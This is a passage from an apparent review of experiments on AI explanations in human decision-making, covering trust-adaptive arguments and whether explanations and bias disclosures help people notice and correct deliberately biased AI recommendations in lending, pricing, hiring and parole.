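If an argument for the AI's answer makes people accept it more often and an argument against it makes them accept it less often, a system could choose which to show based on the mistake a person is likely to make. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 questions in a row, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

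Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust beforehand was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore showed people an argument for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5 and reasons to doubt it when their trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant with explanations written by GPT-4o, but one used a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, counting only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI.

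Showing the same explanations on every question worked less well. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting arguments, and high-trust users who always saw counterarguments from an overconfident assistant did worse than with no explanation. This may be why paired arguments had mixed results in the fact-checking study, where everyone saw them on every claim. But some of the benefit of showing explanations selectively may come from slowing people down, since a forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance. The comparison is also imperfect because an explanation that changes a decision can change the person's later trust, and therefore which of their decisions count as high-trust.

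The method also depends on knowing how much a person trusts the system at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason measured this by asking people after every question, which would be tiresome in ordinary use. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers, but none reliably identified when it was very high or very low.

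## Explanations and bias through protected or proxy features

A reader can catch a fact-checking system's mistake by checking the claim. Bias in a lending system is harder to catch because it is a pattern across many decisions. Some women repay their loans late, so a prediction that one woman will be late doesn't show that the model is biased.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people notice and correct a model's bias. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Gender is a protected feature, meaning that decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend on it. Bias is direct if the model uses gender itself, but a model that never receives the applicant's gender can still be biased indirectly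 through a proxy feature, one that is correlated with gender. The proxy in this study was the applicant's university. Women's colleges enrol almost only women, so a model that marks applicants down for attending Bryn Mawr College is marking down women.

If a model is directly biased, an explanation can show the user that the applicant's gender counted against her. If the bias is indirect, the explanation might show that attending Bryn Mawr counted against her, and the user has to know that it is a women's college to see the problem. US law forbids lenders from considering gender, so indirect bias is probably more common in real lending.

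### The parity ratio

Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by demographic parity, calculated here as a ratio:

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted.

Accepting an applicant means predicting that they will repay on time. A parity of 1 means that women and men have equal acceptance rates. In every set of ten applicants, the model accepted two of the five women and three of the five men:

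(2/5) / (3/5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

Under the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below four fifths is evidence of adverse impact on the disadvantaged group. The researchers applied this 80% rule to loans, and the model fails it with a ratio of 0.67. A participant who followed every prediction would have the same ratio. One who accepted the same three men and one more woman would have a ratio of 1.

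### How the loan study worked

The applicants came from about 14,000 real loans on Prosper, a lending website. Because the records do not include gender, the researchers assigned one to each borrower so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They then assigned universities to match. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so that differences in prestige would not affect the results.

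The predictions came from logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature, so an explanation could show how much each feature had actually contributed. The explanation was a chart, with blue bars for features that pointed towards repayment on time and red bars for those that pointed towards late repayment. Participants saw five facts from the loan record, such as the amount and the applicant's occupation, plus either gender or university.

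The researchers recruited 369 people online and kept the responses of 350. These participants were in six groups, three of which saw explanations. Everyone judged ten applicants, filled in a survey, read a disclosure, judged ten more and filled in the survey again.

All six groups received a bias disclosure, which described the 80% rule and reported that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Two of the four groups with indirect bias also received a correlation disclosure, a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other two read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with an example about zip codes and race.

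### Noticing bias and acting on it

The surveys asked participants how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the AI was fair across genders. A lower rating means people noticed the bias, and higher parity means they corrected for it. Asterisks in the table mark changes significant at the researchers' corrected threshold of 0.0175.

| Change | Direct bias: fairness rating | Direct bias: parity | Indirect bias: fairness rating | Indirect bias: parity |
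|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosure, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Both disclosures, without explanations | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Both disclosures, with explanations | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and all disclosures, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

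Participants who saw explanations were much more likely to call the model unfair when its bias was direct, but no better at noticing indirect bias. Their own decisions became less fair in both cases, even when the bias was direct, because they accepted fewer of the five women in each set while their acceptance of men hardly changed. The acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points under direct bias and 7 under indirect bias.

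Participants still made fairer decisions than the model did alone, with or without explanations, but explanations made them correct less of its bias.

Disclosures had the opposite effect under indirect bias. People who had explanations and then read both disclosures accepted 10 percentage points more women than before, and their parity rose by 0.16. But because explanations had lowered parity in the first place, they ended up about where people with neither had started (last row of the table). The estimates are imprecise enough that a true gain of about 0.1 over that starting point is possible.

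Goyal and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor disclosures are sufficient alone, but the evidence that disclosures need explanations is weak. Under indirect bias, the two disclosures raised parity by 0.16 with explanations and 0.06 without. By a rough calculation, a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The groups without explanations were also smaller, with 45 to 51 people compared with 68 or 69, so a real effect was easier to miss. Under direct bias, the disclosure raised parity by 0.09 with or without explanations. On these figures, disclosing the bias without explanations would do at least as well as providing both.

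### Participants' reasons and their trust

The researchers also asked participants to justify some of their decisions in writing. People used their own opinions of a college when they saw no explanation, though one had never heard of Kenyon, and tended to adopt the model's assessment when they saw one. "The applicant didn't go to a good college," one participant wrote about someone from a women's college. The red bar seems to have given people a reason to reject her that had no obvious connection to gender.

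Disclosing the model's bias did not persuade every participant. One wrote afterwards that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others recognised the bias but chose "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. A participant who doubted a prediction that a woman would be late, but was not sure enough to reverse it, was therefore counted as accepting it. This scoring rule may explain some of the gap between noticing bias and acting on it.

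People with more dispositional trust, or trust in AI generally, made less fair decisions under both kinds of bias. Under indirect bias, they were also more likely to rate the model as fair. The link between dispositional trust and parity was no longer significant in the analyses that included disclosures, although with explanations it was still in the same direction.

Explanations affected learned trust, or trust in this particular model, differently under direct and indirect bias. Under direct bias, they made people feel that the AI worked less well, even though people followed its bias more closely. Judging by a survey of trust alone, the explanations would have seemed to make people more careful. Under indirect bias, explanations made the model seem more predictable and did not significantly lower trust on any question. Once people had also read both disclosures, they had less confidence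 in the system, felt less safe relying on it and were warier of it.

### What the loan study can support

Explanations raised measured accuracy by four percentage points under direct bias and two under indirect bias. This gain does not show that explanations improved anyone's judgment, because the researchers calculated accuracy from outcomes that included the gender gap they had added. If half of all borrowers repay on time, and a woman and a man each have a 50% chance of doing so judging by everything except gender, the study's formula gives her a 40% chance and him a 60% chance. A participant who accepts both can expect to be right half the time, while one who rejects her and accepts him can expect to be right 60% of the time, so following the bias raises the score. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the lack of true outcomes as a key limitation and say it is part of the reason they used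 parity.

Parity is a disputed measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual objection that if two groups really differ in how many of their members qualify, equal acceptance rates can require accepting people who do not. An alternative, equality of opportunity, compares acceptance rates only among those who qualify. The objection applies to the loan data only because the researchers made women repay on time less often in it. Goyal and colleagues reply that lay people find parity easier to understand than the alternatives and closer to their own idea of fairness, and that no set of decisions can satisfy every definition at once.

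A further weakness of the disclosure results is that no group judged all twenty applicants without reading a disclosure. Some of the change between the first ten and the last ten may therefore come from practice, or from the survey in between, which was the first time anyone had mentioned fairness to the participants. Comparing the groups that did and did not receive the correlation disclosure avoids this problem. Among people with explanations, parity rose by 0.16 with the correlation disclosure and by 0.10 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation disclosure did clearly affect the reasons people gave for disagreeing with the model. The share who cited unfairness rose by 22 percentage points with it and by 3 without it.

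The harmful effect of explanations is better supported, because the study compared different people on their first ten applicants, before any disclosure. The participants were not loan officers. The researchers answer that ordinary people do make lending decisions on sites like Prosper, and say they chose features anyone could understand. They still call for studies with experts and with higher stakes.

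### Explanations that point to race or gender

An earlier experiment also found that explanations made decisions less fair. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin had 459 people act as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York. An AI predicted the lowest price each host would accept. Its predictions were strongly biased against Black hosts in some conditions, and in some conditions colours showed how each feature, including the host's race, had affected the prediction.

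Participants judged one pair of very similar listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. Without explanations, the median participant bid the same for both. With explanations, the median bid for the Black host was lower by 3.6% of the client's budget, or about $7 on a budget of $200. The effect is small but in the same direction as the loan results, which involved a different task and a different protected feature. When participants then bid on ten more listings without the AI, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups.

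Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found something different in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. The AI got six of them wrong, always in line with stereotypes, labelling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, but some participants saw job-related words highlighted, such as "research", others saw gendered words highlighted, such as "wife", and the rest saw no highlights.

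People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw job-related words highlighted. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, they also overrode the AI more often, by 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with 59% for people with no highlights and 57% for someone who always agreed with the AI.

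By one measure, the gendered highlights made decisions fairer. Without highlights, people mistook women professors for teachers 19 percentage points more often than they did men professors. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to 10 points because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore warn against taking a smaller gap as a sign that people are better at spotting the AI's errors.

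People resisted gender bias in the biographies but went along with it in the loan study, possibly because only the loan explanations offered other grounds for agreeing with the model. The model behind the gendered highlights used only words associated with gender, whereas the loan charts showed gender alongside the loan amount, occupation and other features. Some participants who rejected a woman said that they had ignored her gender and that the other bars were bad enough. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a biased model is harder to resist when its predictions also rest on some good reasons.

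### People overseeing biased recommendations

More recently, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow biased recommendations when no one has told them about the bias. They gave 528 people four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the condition, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Without AI, people showed no significant preference by race. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a well-paid job, people chose mostly white candidates about 90% of the time, and when it recommended only the Black, Asian or Hispanic pair, they favoured those candidates just as often. The recommendations often swayed even participants who called them poor.

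This design made it easy to go along with the AI. The four qualified résumés were about equally good, and anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so using the AI to break the tie was not unreasonable. People might resist the AI more when following its bias means rejecting a better candidate.

Experience does not seem to solve the problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals did not defer heavily to the AI, and an early summary from EU Policy Lab (2024) described them as largely ignoring it, but they followed biased advice as often as fair advice, in 55% of cases. In a later account of the results, EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that a fair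 AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, so changing the model partly corrected a problem that human oversight had not.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of oversight in recruiting. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. Recruiters who searched manually scored 0.813. These findings are compatible with the experiments above. People who use a biased AI usually make fairer decisions than it would make alone, as the loan participants did, but they may be less fair than they would have been without it, as in the résumé and rental experiments. Goyal and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so they could compare their participants' decisions only with the AI's.

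Daish and colleagues tried explaining the bias itself, which is close to combining a chart with a disclosure. They asked 48 lay people to each grant or deny parole under three conditions, in varying order: with no AI, with simulated AI recommendations, and with those recommendations plus a simulated chart of how biased the AI was and against which race. The average gap between a participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with recommendations alone and 14 with the chart added.

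However, participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and chance makes such gaps larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the racial gaps they observed are almost exactly what coin tossing would produce. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the chart made anyone fairer. A better test would use the same number of decisions in each condition.
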